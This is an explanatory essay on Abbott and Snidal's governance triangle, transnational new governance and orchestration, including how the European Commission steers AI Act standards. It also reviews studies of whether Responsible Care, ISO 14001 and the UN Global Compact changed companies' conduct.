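# Abbott and Snidal's governance triangle and transnational new governance

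## What is the governance triangle, and why does it matter who controls a standard?

The governance triangle is a diagram that sorts voluntary standards for business conduct by who controls them: states, firms or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Kenneth W. Abbott and Duncan Snidal presented it in *The Governance Triangle* (2009), a chapter in a book on the politics of global regulation. Abbott is a legal scholar at Arizona State University who works on international institutions. Snidal is a political scientist who studies cooperation between states. He was at the University of Chicago when they drew the triangle and was later at Oxford. Their 2009 law review article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, starts from the diagram and proposes that governments and international organisations do more to steer these standards.

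The standards deal with workers' rights, human rights and the environment. A typical one commits a clothing brand to buy only from factories that employ no children. No law obliges the brand to join. How far its promise can be trusted depends a good deal on who wrote the rules, who checks compliance and who can punish a breach, and the triangle is a way to compare schemes on those points. The chapter is behind a paywall, but the political scientist Robert Gorwa quotes it with page numbers in *The platform governance triangle* (2019), a free article that applies the model to online content and cites the chapter as "2009b".

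### Why voluntary standards multiplied

In conventional regulation, a state makes a binding rule, inspects for compliance, and punishes those who break it. Each step is harder when production crosses borders. A brand may buy from suppliers in a dozen countries where its home government cannot inspect and the local government may have few inspectors. Internationally, states regulate mainly through treaties and intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) such as the United Nations. Most treaties bind governments, which must then impose the obligations on companies. Abbott and Snidal judge that treaties and IGOs have failed to regulate international business adequately.

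Abbott and Snidal trace the new schemes to a standoff between NGOs and business. NGOs demanded stricter rules, and sweatshop scandals, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill won them public support. Business mostly fought binding regulation, but a growing number of large firms, concerned about their reputations, accepted some responsibility for their own conduct and that of their suppliers. All sides then began to build institutions, alone or together. Later counts also show growth in such joint institutions. E-International Relations, an online publication, reports that transnational public-private partnerships rose from 26 to 167 over three decades. Meanwhile, the number of new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN fell from about 35 in each decade between 1950 and 2000 to 20 in the following decade, and to none between 2011 and 2013.

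Private bodies run most of the new schemes. Often the firms in charge are the ones whose conduct the rules are supposed to change, which is the main reason to ask who controls a standard.

### Standards that a firm gains by ignoring

Abbott and Snidal call this activity regulatory standard-setting, which means making and applying voluntary, non-binding rules of business conduct where each firm would gain by ignoring them. This incentive to ignore the rules separates it from technical standardisation, such as much of the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In an earlier working paper, *International "Standards" and International Governance*, they made the same distinction using two models from game theory. Regulation deals with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither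 defected. Technical standards deal with a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do what the other is doing.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a standard calls for two firms to clean their waste water. Cleaning costs a firm 3 and gives each of the two firms a benefit of 2, through a healthier river and a better reputation for the industry. If both clean, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2 at no cost. Suppose a different standard sets the size of shipping containers. Each firm gets 2 if both use the standard size and 0 if their containers do not match.

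| One firm's payoff | Other firm follows the standard | Other firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Waste water: follow | 1 | −1 |
| Waste water: ignore | 2 | 0 |
| Containers: follow | 2 | 0 |
| Containers: ignore | 0 | 0 |

With waste water, a firm gets 1 more by ignoring the standard than by following it, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore ignore it and get 0, although both would get 1 if they followed it. With containers, a firm that leaves the common size loses 2 and gains nothing, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Food companies that voluntarily pledge to cut salt face the same incentive to ignore a standard as the firms in the waste water case. *The Political Economy of Healthy and Sustainable Food Systems*, which introduces a special journal issue, reports Trevena and colleagues' finding that competition and the costs of doing business, among other outside pressures,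 make such pledges largely ineffective.

With the same numbers, following the waste-water standard becomes the better choice in both columns if ignoring it lowers a firm's payoff by more than 1, say because a large customer drops the firm. A voluntary scheme therefore needs someone to notice breaches and someone willing to impose the penalty. If the two polluters control the scheme, they can write an excellent rule without providing for monitoring or penalties.

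Rules of this kind are soft law, norms that are not legally binding. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) treated a rule as harder the more precise it is, the more strongly it obliges, and the more the parties delegate its application to a third party such as a court. Voluntary business standards create only weak obligations, but they can be precise, and many delegate the checking to outside auditors.

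### Three corners and seven zones

Abbott and Snidal sort the participants into three groups. "State" covers governments and the organisations they form, such as the European Union and the UN. "Firm" covers single companies and industry associations. "NGO" covers everyone else who takes part, including campaign groups, unions, academics and activist investors. Each group has a corner of the triangle, with states at the top, firms at the lower right and NGOs at the lower left.

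Each scheme is then shown as a dot, whose position reflects the "governance shares" of the three groups, or roughly how much influence each has over how the scheme is run. The closer the dot is to a corner, the larger that group's share. If we treat the three shares as adding up to 100 per cent, a scheme with 50 per cent firm control, 40 per cent NGO control and 10 per cent state control would lie just above the bottom edge, a little to the right of the middle. However, Abbott and Snidal place the dots by judgement, not by formula.

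A group's share measures its control over a scheme, which can be very small even when the scheme is entirely about that group's behaviour. For example, companies carried out the Sullivan Principles, a code for firms doing business in South Africa under apartheid, but the scheme sits in the NGO corner of the triangle because, according to Gorwa, civil society led it.

Lines inside the triangle divide it into seven zones, one for each group and each combination of groups. Abbott and Snidal (2010) explain in *International regulation without international government* that one group dominates in each of zones 1 to 3, two share control in each of zones 4 to 6, and all three matter in zone 7. Most of the examples below are ones Gorwa takes from the original diagram.

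| Zone | Who controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States | Government eco-labels, such as Germany's Blue Angel (1978) |
| 2 | Firms | Sustainable Forestry Initiative (1994); Gap's own supply-chain projects |
| 3 | NGOs | Sullivan Principles |
| 4 | States and firms | UN Global Compact, a set of principles for companies |
| 5 | States and NGOs | No example in Gorwa's account |
| 6 | Firms and NGOs | Forest Stewardship Council (1993) |
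| 7 | All three | Kimberley Process, on conflict diamonds; Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative |

Gorwa identifies the dot marked "ECO" as the Blue Angel, while the notes to Abbott and Snidal's 2010 article suggest that it stands for the European Union's ecolabel. Public authorities run both labels, so the dot belongs at the top either way. Examples in zone 5 are probably scarce because states that want to act without firms can legislate, and a voluntary code that gives firms no say needs some other way to get them to sign.

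The zones don't show a scheme's size or ambition. Rugmark, which certifies rugs from South Asia as free of child labour, gets one dot, as does the Global Compact, which covers human rights, labour, the environment and corruption across many industries worldwide.

Abbott and Snidal also drew the triangle at different dates, and the later versions have far more dots. According to Gorwa's history of the field, many early codes of conduct developed under large international organisations, close to the top of the triangle, such as the code Nestlé agreed with the World Health Organization in 1984 after a years-long consumer boycott. Later, NGOs and industry groups increasingly founded their own schemes, on subjects including sustainability and labour rights, and the lower part of the triangle filled up. By 2009, Abbott and Snidal wrote that firms, NGOs or combinations of the two governed most of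 the arrangements. In their 2010 article, they link the labour, human rights and environmental schemes to late twentieth-century globalisation, when production and information moved across borders much more freely but workers did not.

### Two labels for timber

Forestry offers the clearest comparison because two schemes with different controllers certify the same product. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began in 1993 as a non-profit that brought together NGOs, companies, academics and individuals from more than 60 countries. It certifies timber from forests that meet its standards. NGOs had a relatively large say in the FSC, and its standards were fairly strict.

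Not long afterwards, companies set up a competing label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Its rules suited the industry better, and critics have called it greenwashing, a show of environmental concern without the substance. On the triangle, the FSC lies on the edge between NGOs and firms, while the SFI lies in the firm corner and is less strict, as the waste-water example would suggest.

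One pair of schemes cannot establish a rule, but the conservation organisation WWF (2021) provides a little more evidence. It reports that forest schemes with active participation by communities and NGOs tend to score higher on its assessment tool. In its experience, such schemes are more likely to address the issues that civil society cares about and to make certificate holders comply. This evidence deserves only modest weight. WWF built the tool partly on its own conservation objectives and expert opinion, and it is not a neutral judge because it is itself an NGO and helped to found the FSC.

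The two schemes also compete. Once the SFI existed, a timber company that found the FSC too demanding could join the SFI instead and still put a green label on its wood. That limits how far the FSC can raise its standards without losing members. The FSC still has wide reach, with more than 65,000 certified companies and 1,600 forests by its own current count. Competition may also push the SFI to raise its standards, since buyers who know the stricter label can compare the weaker one with it. Gorwa, following the political scientist Luc Fransen, describes such contests as a politics of legitimacy, in which schemes compete for recognition and may try to undercut one another.

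### What each group lacks

Abbott and Snidal argue that control by one group can be a problem even if that group is well-meaning, because a scheme needs four competencies from its members. Independence is freedom from the interests that the rules are meant to restrain. Representativeness means speaking for the people the conduct affects. Expertise is knowledge of the industry and of the harm. Operational capacity is the staff, money and authority to carry out decisions.

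Gorwa's summary of the chapter describes each group's strengths and weaknesses. NGOs can be highly independent and representative and can press for strict rules, but they cannot implement or enforce anything without the cooperation of companies. Firms have the expertise and can change their own behaviour, but their need for profit makes them less independent and representative. Some states have money, expertise, administrators and courts, but even they rely on company managers to put a rule into practice.

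The competencies matter at different stages of regulation. Abbott and Snidal identify five: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. A hypothetical standard on fire exits in garment factories that supply foreign brands would go through all five.

Someone first has to make locked exits a public issue. NGOs do this well because they earn nothing from the factory, whereas the brands have a reason to keep quiet. In negotiations, the brands know what the buildings and delivery dates allow, but they cannot speak for the workers. Unions and campaign groups come closer to representing them, but if they draft the standard alone, they may write a good one that no company adopts.

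Only the factory's managers can implement the standard, which means unlocking doors and building staircases. Monitors need to be both independent and on the spot, and few organisations are both. The brand has staff in the factory but would be judging its own supplier. An NGO has no such conflict of interest, but it cannot visit thousands of sites without access and a budget. To enforce the standard, the local state could fine the owner or close the building if it has a working inspectorate. The brand's home state has no inspectors there. The brand can cancel its orders, though this would hurt its own business, and an NGO can publicise the breach and hope that customers care.

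Abbott and Snidal conclude that "no actor group, even the advanced democratic state, possesses all the competencies" that effective regulation across borders requires. Schemes often have gaps at the later stages, such as monitoring and enforcement. Ethical Consumer, a British research organisation, notes that the Global Compact has no system for monitoring or auditing its members. The Global Reporting Initiative publishes standards for companies' sustainability reports but, by Abbott and Snidal's account, does not monitor, certify or enforce their use.

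The argument supports mixed schemes, and Gorwa reports that this literature widely accepts that initiatives run by a single group seldom bring meaningful reform. However, a scheme's need for all four competencies does not mean that including all three groups will make it work. Each group that joins also gains a chance to weaken the rules, and a group can have a seat on the board without having a share of the control. Determining whether mixed schemes change conduct more than single-group schemes requires evidence beyond the diagram.

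### Bargaining in the shadow of the state

Firms, NGOs and states have reason to bargain because each lacks something that another has. Firms want the credibility that NGOs can lend, and NGOs need firms to carry out the rules. States want to reach some of their goals without having to legislate, and only they can threaten to impose binding rules. Each will join a scheme only if it expects to do better inside than outside, so the terms depend on what each could get elsewhere.

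According to Gorwa, Abbott and Snidal see firms as founding their own schemes to strengthen their bargaining position with states and NGOs, gain good publicity, and avoid costlier regulation. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative fits the first purpose well, because a company that already has a label can turn down the Forest Stewardship Council's terms more easily than a company without one.

Firms that join a voluntary scheme to avoid regulation are responding to what the chapter's subtitle calls the shadow of the state, which is the influence that possible or existing law has on schemes the state does not run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a law that would cost it 10, unless the industry acts first. The expected cost is 4, so the firm should accept a voluntary scheme that costs it up to 4 if the scheme would remove the threat entirely.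 If the chance of a law falls to 10 per cent, the firm will pay no more than 1 and the industry will offer a much weaker scheme, even though the firm's attitude to the environment has not changed.

Companies can thus face pressure to adopt a standard that is formally voluntary. Gorwa cites Natasha Tusikov, who argues that internet companies sign the European Union's codes of conduct under the threat of legislation, even though the codes aren't binding. Voluntary schemes also build on the minimum requirements set by existing law.

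Voluntary schemes can also weaken the threat of law that produced them. Gorwa reports a study by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), whose surveys and experiments suggest that voluntary commitments by firms could reduce support for environmental regulation among activists, legislators and the general public. If that holds widely, a firm that signs a weak code gains good publicity and also makes a law less likely, so it would have to concede less in the next bargain. A scheme may sit deep in the firm corner of the triangle because a government threatened to regulate and then lost interest. The triangle does not show this, because it records shares of control inside a scheme and not pressure from outside.

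### Limits of the diagram

Abbott and Snidal describe the zone boundaries and dots as "not intended as precise representations of complex arrangements". It is meaningful that the FSC lies further from the firm corner than the SFI does, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a given scheme falls just inside zone 4 or just inside zone 7, and little should depend on the answer.

Abbott and Snidal also acknowledge that control of a scheme can differ across the five stages, such as between negotiating rules and enforcing them. If NGOs dominate the committee that writes a standard but firms choose and pay the auditors, a single point on the triangle has to average the two. Showing the stages separately would be more useful to anyone trying to judge whether the standard is effectively enforced.

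Gorwa adds that each corner lumps unlike actors together. The NGO corner includes a trade union with a million members, a university researcher and an investor who owns shares in the company under scrutiny, who differ greatly in their independence and in whom they represent. A company seeking a respectable position on the triangle could fill its board with friendly academics and get the same NGO share as one that admits its fiercest critics. The state corner is just as mixed, since it includes both a single ministry and the whole UN. Papaevangelou (2021), in *The existential stakes of platform governance*, argues for going beyond the three groups to include citizens and news organisations. Adding corners would address that concern, but the diagram would no longer fit on a flat page.

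## What should governments and international organisations do about private standards?

Most of the schemes on the triangle sit near the bottom, where firms and NGOs are in charge and states have little say. In their 2009 law review article, Abbott and Snidal recommend that states and IGOs leave most of these schemes in private hands, but steer them and support the better ones. They prefer this to using binding law to replace schemes that governments find too weak. They call the steering "orchestration", which means governing indirectly by enlisting and supporting other bodies that set or apply the rules. They call the whole system, a decentralised mass of mostly private standards with states and IGOs as orchestrators, "transnational new governance".

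### Old Governance and New Governance

The proposal adapts a model that scholars developed for regulation within a single country. Old Governance is conventional regulation by binding state rules. New Governance covers such varied practices that scholars often define it only by contrast with Old Governance. Abbott and Snidal describe it more specifically by naming four elements, each of which changes the state's role. The last column of the table gives the international version.

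| | Old Governance | New Governance in one country | Transnational new governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The state | The state, together with firms, NGOs and other bodies | Mostly private schemes |
| Whose expertise | Officials | Everyone who takes part | Everyone who takes part |
| The state's main job | Making and enforcing rules | Orchestration | Orchestration by states and IGOs, which so far do little of it |
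| Type of rule | Binding law | Soft law, alongside binding law or in place of it | Almost entirely soft law |

Suppose a government wants paint factories to release less solvent into the air. Under Old Governance, it sets a limit for every factory and sends inspectors. Under New Governance, it might negotiate a target with the industry association, let each factory decide how to meet it, and require independent audits. The factories know their own equipment better than the government does, and the government can still legislate if they miss the target.

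Industrialised countries have widely adopted pollution agreements of this kind. Abbott and Snidal also cite the regulation scholar John Braithwaite, who argues that New Governance may be even more valuable in developing countries, where the state often lacks the capacity to regulate by conventional means. Both models are ideal types, and real regulators mix them.

### What changes across borders

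The ministry in the paint example has a great deal of power in reserve. In *Taking responsive regulation transnational*, Abbott and Snidal (2013) explain that a related theory of regulation assumes a domestic setting, where one agency has clear jurisdiction, plenty of information and the option of severe penalties. Across borders, they find many regulators, public and private, each with limited authority and information and only modest penalties.

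Abbott (2012), in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance*, notes that virtually no intergovernmental organisation (IGO) can bind states without their consent or bind private companies at all. IGOs therefore need private schemes more than national governments do, but have less power to control them. They also tend to get involved late. In the domestic model, the state brings private bodies into its own regulatory system, whereas many international schemes began because their founders had given up on governments.

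Abbott and Snidal accept that New Governance cannot simply be copied to the international level. They still think it suits that level well because it requires less of states and IGOs than treaties do, since others write the standards, find the auditors and recruit the firms. They propose it because states and IGOs are weak, but that weakness is also the main difficulty, because the system still needs states and IGOs to orchestrate it.

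### State failure and market failure

In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal expect orchestration to ease what they call "state failure", the shortcomings of treaties and IGOs. An IGO that works through private schemes can influence companies it has no power to regulate, even when its member states are deadlocked. Abbott and Snidal also expect orchestration to ease "market failure", the disorder that results when anyone can found a scheme and nobody coordinates them.

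Abbott describes this disorder in environmental regulation. Schemes cluster around consumer brands, which NGOs can embarrass, and neglect industries that shoppers never see. Several certify carbon offsets, but few deal with adapting to climate change. Consumers struggle to tell the labels apart, and a company can pick whichever scheme has the weakest requirements.

Small producers also pay more than their share. If, for example, buyers demanded three labels and each required a $500 audit, a farmer who sold $10,000 of coffee a year would spend 15 per cent of that on audits. A plantation that sold $1 million would spend 1.5 per cent, even if its audits cost ten times as much.

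An orchestrator could press the three labels to accept one another's audits, endorse the strictest of them, or help found a scheme in a neglected industry. It would not want to merge all the schemes into one. Abbott points out that variety allows experiments, limits the damage when one scheme fails, and lets outsiders compare rival schemes, which has helped raise standards in forestry.

Public involvement does not guarantee a better spread of schemes. Nearly 350 partnerships linked to the UN's 2002 development summit in Johannesburg had registered with a UN commission by 2012. Abbott reports that Liliana Andonova and Marc Levy found these partnerships followed the interests of donor countries and IGOs more closely than the gaps in regulation. An orchestrator may likewise steer private schemes towards its own interests.

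### The orchestration deficit

The 2009 article contains a descriptive claim and a normative one, and a reader can accept one without the other. The descriptive claim is that the schemes are growing into an increasingly dense and interlinked system that complements state regulation. Links between schemes are better evidence of this than a rising number of schemes, which would not be enough because the schemes might be unrelated. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, based its standard partly on a code from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO later used the council's standard as a partial model for its own guidelines.

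Abbott and Snidal argue that states and IGOs should strengthen this system. Someone who thinks voluntary schemes delay binding law could agree that the system exists but still want governments to stay out of it.

Abbott and Snidal also argue that states, and especially IGOs, have incentives to promote the system because it is the best way to reach their own regulatory goals. In a note to the 2010 article, they explain that this can be a prediction or a piece of advice. They predict that an IGO will orchestrate if it cares about policy results and understands its options. If it has other goals or does not see the potential, they are saying that it ought to orchestrate. This is candid, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because an IGO that does not orchestrate can be treated as one that needs the advice rather than as evidence against the prediction.

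Abbott and Snidal place most IGOs in the second group. They argue that states and IGOs do far less steering than they could, and call this shortfall the "orchestration deficit". Abbott's 2012 example is the preparation for that year's UN sustainable development conference in Rio de Janeiro. Negotiators discussed at length whether to upgrade the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or create a new council, but almost entirely ignored private schemes.

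Abbott speculates about the reasons for the deficit. Diplomats are used to negotiations between states that end in commitments by states. Governments disagree so much about sustainable development that they would struggle to approve a larger role for private schemes. They may also dislike private rules that reach companies inside their borders, and Nordic countries opposed the creation of the Marine Stewardship Council.

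IGOs answer to these same governments, but Abbott thinks they have more room to act than it seems, because divided member states find it as hard to block an initiative as to approve one. UNEP's work with private schemes came mainly from a division in Paris, far from its headquarters in Nairobi. Abbott acknowledges that IGO staff may use such independence to serve their organisation rather than its mission.

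### Conditions and encouragement

Directive orchestration steers private schemes through legal requirements or conditions attached to benefits. For example, companies join the EU's environmental management scheme, EMAS, voluntarily, but may display its logo only if they maintain a verified system for managing their environmental impact and publish reports on it.

The benefit can also be money. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that finances private firms in developing countries, makes its funds conditional on environmental management systems, impact assessments and public reports. The lender can ask for more because a firm needs a loan more than it needs a logo. The 2010 article cites an objection from Arnold and Whitford (2006), who suggest that states should make such management systems mandatory instead.

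By 2012, Abbott had moved both cases into a separate category, "regulatory cooperation", because the public body deals with the companies directly. The EU's rules on illegal timber are a better example of steering through a private scheme. Abbott wrote that year that the EU accepted certificates from schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council as evidence that a company had taken due care to avoid illegal wood. Several European governments also accepted these certificates from bidders for public contracts. Public authorities gave companies a reason to join a scheme that no government ran, and could have stopped accepting its certificates if its standards had slipped.

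Facilitative orchestration relies on convening, funding, advising or endorsing. The standard example is UNEP's part in creating the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the sustainability reporting body. According to *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (2014), two American non-profits worked with UNEP to bring the interested parties together, endorsed the new organisation, and gave it early administrative support. GRI then became independent, with UNEP's public endorsement. UNEP has called itself a catalyst, which seems fair, since the non-profits did much of the orchestrating.

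Abbott and Snidal emphasise facilitative orchestration more than directive orchestration. An IGO with little money and no power to legislate can still call a meeting or praise a good standard. But Abbott and Snidal note that endorsement cannot make up for a scheme's structural weaknesses, such as GRI's lack of monitoring.

### Orchestration and delegation

Governments also govern indirectly when they hire a contractor or set up an agency, and the 2009 article left open how orchestration differs from this. Abbott and Snidal addressed this question with the political scientists Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015). They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, which the governor can take back. In orchestration, the governor enlists a third party that already has its own authority and takes part voluntarily because it shares the governor's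 goal. The governor can offer or withhold support but cannot give orders.

The two arrangements tend to go wrong in different ways. A governor that delegates can pick the most capable agent, but the agent may not do what the governor wants. For example, many cities hired private companies to run their water supply, and many of those companies neglected the maintenance their contracts covered.

An orchestrator has to pick a partner that shares its goals, but such a partner may not be capable enough. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo supported multi-ethnic NGOs that sincerely wanted reconciliation. But these NGOs had little influence because people on every side despised them for refusing to take sides.

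Abbott and colleagues treat the difference as a continuum. For example, a government that cannot replace its only capable weapons supplier may have a formal contract, but in practice it has to persuade the supplier to cooperate. They also warn that tight control can destroy what made a third party useful. A central bank's promise of low inflation, for instance, is credible only if the government cannot easily overrule the bank.

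Orchestration also weakens democratic accountability, because voters, who can remove a government, have no control over a private body that the government merely encourages. Abbott and colleagues reply that voters often have little real control over a long chain of delegation either.

### How the European Commission steers AI standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines delegation and orchestration. It imposes binding requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk, but leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

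This puts the case at the edge of Abbott and Snidal's theory, which deals with voluntary standards, which firms can legally ignore. A company may ignore an AI Act standard too, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. State pressure is unusually strong here because the law already exists. The subject matter still fits the theory, because some of the standards deal with bias in AI systems, and deciding how much bias is acceptable is a different kind of problem from agreeing on the size of a shipping container.

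In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge studied how the Commission tries to keep control of the work it has handed over. They compared three cases: CEN-CENELEC, two European bodies that work together; ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body; and the international bodies ISO and IEC, which they treat as one case. They examined more than fifty primary documents, along with annual reports, webinars and slides, and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. Their account ends in autumn 2025.

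They sort their findings into six kinds of inducement and eleven tactics, ranging from hard legal control to soft influence. The hardest tool is a 2012 EU regulation that recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the only bodies that may write European standards in support of EU law. The EU granted this authority and could withdraw it, so the relationship is largely delegation.

In 2022, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) than the bodies that represent all stakeholders, and threatened to revise the EU's standardisation regulation. An amendment later that year allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission also gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards. ETSI then changed its rules to comply with the amendment.

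The Commission negotiates the content of each request before the standards bodies accept it, but formally has no say over the standard's text after that. With the AI Act, it went further than usual because the standards affect fundamental rights. It told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, that several officials were following the discussions. It also chose to assess the finished standards itself, which it normally leaves to independent consultants. A standard that fails this assessment is not listed in the Official Journal and loses most of its legal value.

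The Commission also uses softer tactics. An expert group it set up promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the idea has since appeared in the work of ISO and CEN-CENELEC. In 2023, the Commission founded a forum where governments, standards bodies, industry and civil society discuss priorities. It also helps fund the European standards bodies, together with four non-EU countries. ETSI's income from this source fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. The cut shows that the Commission has financial leverage over ETSI, but Hennessy and Mügge found no public explanation for it, so it may not have been meant as punishment.

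ISO and IEC are much harder to steer. They had authority long before the EU recognised them and would carry on without that recognition, though they would lose some credibility. The EU acts as an orchestrator towards them. It obliges the European bodies to let certain civil society groups take part, but some ISO and IEC committees have turned away the European Trade Union Confederation.

The content of the standards has also caused friction. An ISO/IEC standard on managing AI deals mainly with risks to the organisation's operations, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. European standard-setters judged the ISO/IEC standard unsuitable for the Act.

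The most drastic step came in October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC interrupted its normal consensus process and announced that a small drafting group would finish six badly delayed standards. Hennessy and Mügge call this unprecedented. They do not establish that the Commission demanded it, but argue that if so, the Commission came close to taking over CEN-CENELEC's authority. National standards bodies, including American and European ones, voiced concern.

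Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. The EU relies on these bodies partly because companies and other countries see them as independent experts, much as a central bank is useful because the government does not run it. But leaving the bodies alone also has drawbacks. Civil society groups already complain that large technology companies have captured the European committee on AI, which has more than 1,000 experts.

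The warning is a reasoned forecast, and Hennessy and Mügge say it is too early to tell what the effects will be. Their evidence on what happens in committee rooms is also thin. They chose interviewees largely by availability, and those interviewees would talk only off the record. Two standard-setters and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Commission officials had intervened in drafting sessions, but Hennessy and Mügge considered this too little evidence to list such intervention among the tactics they had observed.

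## Do voluntary standards change what companies do?

Steering private standards is worth a government's effort only if those standards can change how companies behave. Abbott and Snidal's account of competencies implies that schemes lacking independence or monitoring should achieve less than schemes with both. Studies of three schemes, one in chemicals, one in environmental management and the UN Global Compact, allow a rough check. The studies all cover American companies, which face working regulators and courts at home, so the results may not apply in countries where the state is weak.

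### Why members are hard to compare with non-members

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members may have differed from non-members before they joined, a problem known as self-selection. Suppose factories that break pollution rules 5 per cent of the time join a scheme, factories that break them 15 per cent of the time stay out, and the scheme has no effect on either group. Members will still break the rules a third as often as non-members. If instead the worst polluters join because they most need the good publicity, a useful scheme can look harmful.

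Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how each company changed after it joined, then subtracting the change over the same period among companies that never joined. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the companies. It doesn't help if, say, a new chief executive signs the code and cleans up the factories in the same year, since the factories might have improved without the code.

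### Chemicals: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. Every member had to adopt the code, which listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms assessed their own progress, and in the code's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

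The scheme had no independent members and no outside monitors, so Abbott and Snidal's argument predicts a poor result. Other scholars expected informal pressure to substitute for penalties. They thought executives would shame laggards at meetings, firms would adopt new norms, and better performers would teach the others how to pollute less.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested these views on 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms, using official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

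King and Lenox are confident that the code did not make members improve faster than non-members, but less sure that it slowed members down. In their analysis of each firm's emissions relative to its peers, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method estimates the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

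The main weakness is the comparison group. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards non-members, who then cleaned up faster. If so, part of the gap between the two groups is a benefit of the code. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, report that Responsible Care introduced third-party monitoring in 2005, and that Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found members polluting less than non-members afterwards. The industry still ran the scheme, so its place on the triangle had hardly moved, but outsiders now monitored the member companies.

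### ISO 14001: a standard with outside auditors

ISO launched its environmental management standard, ISO 14001, in 1996. To earn a certificate, a site must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting this up and paying for an audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no pollution limits, but outside auditors normally check each site every year, which they did not do in Responsible Care's early years.

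Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that 151 certified and 3,558 uncertified American facilities spent in breach of clean air rules. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. After adjusting for self-selection and other differences, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

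Most of the effect therefore comes from the adjustment, which uses two models. The first estimates how likely each facility was to join, given its size, past breaches, inspections and neighbourhood. The second estimates the effect of joining on compliance, with a correction based on the first. To separate the effect of joining from the reasons for joining, Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions influence its decision to join but do not otherwise affect whether it breaks the rules. They argue that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities, but a heavy polluter might still find compliance harder for other reasons.

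They got similar results without this assumption, but their correction then depended on a technical assumption about the statistical errors. They also counted a facility as certified if it had joined by the end of 2001, so some of its breaches may have happened before it was certified.

Obeying the law is also different from polluting less. Prakash and Potoski later concluded in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that members on average do both. But Berliner and Prakash cite a study of British facilities by Dahlström and colleagues (2003), which found that neither ISO 14001 nor EMAS, the European Union's own management scheme, improved compliance.

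### The Global Compact: a learning forum

The Global Compact asks a company for a letter from its chief executive supporting ten principles, and then an annual progress report. Nobody verifies the reports. In its early years, the Compact let companies go up to four years without filing a report before removing them from its list.

John Ruggie, who did much to design the UN Global Compact, described its core as a learning forum where companies would discuss case studies and good practice would drive out bad. Georg Kell, its director, said that the Compact kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. Critics replied that such companies would use the UN's blue flag to improve their image and carry on as before, which they called "bluewashing".

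Berliner and Prakash followed 2,950 American firms from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the UN Global Compact. They used ratings of each firm's "strengths" and "concerns" on the environment and human rights. Strengths, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, are mostly cheap to acquire. Concerns, such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour scandals, cost more to fix. An earlier study had found that actual pollution correlated with the environmental concerns but not with the strengths.

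Firms that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than other firms. After they joined, both rose relative to non-members, strengths by about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely firms' scores vary) and concerns by about 0.7. Members thus adopted more policies while their record on the costly problems got worse.

Berliner and Prakash tried several ways of dealing with self-selection, and the results vary more than their conclusion suggests. One method predicts whether a firm would join from the number of other firms in its industry that had joined. It gives effects of 5.1 and 3.5 standard deviations, which are too large to take literally. An industry-wide scandal could also both push firms to join and worsen their ratings, which would undermine the method. In another model, which counts strengths and concerns and allows for fixed differences between firms, the rise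 in strengths is no longer distinguishable from zero and the rise in concerns is only marginally significant. With 42 members, a few bad cases can also strongly affect the results. The study gives good reason to doubt that the Compact improved its American members' conduct, but weaker evidence that it made their conduct worse.

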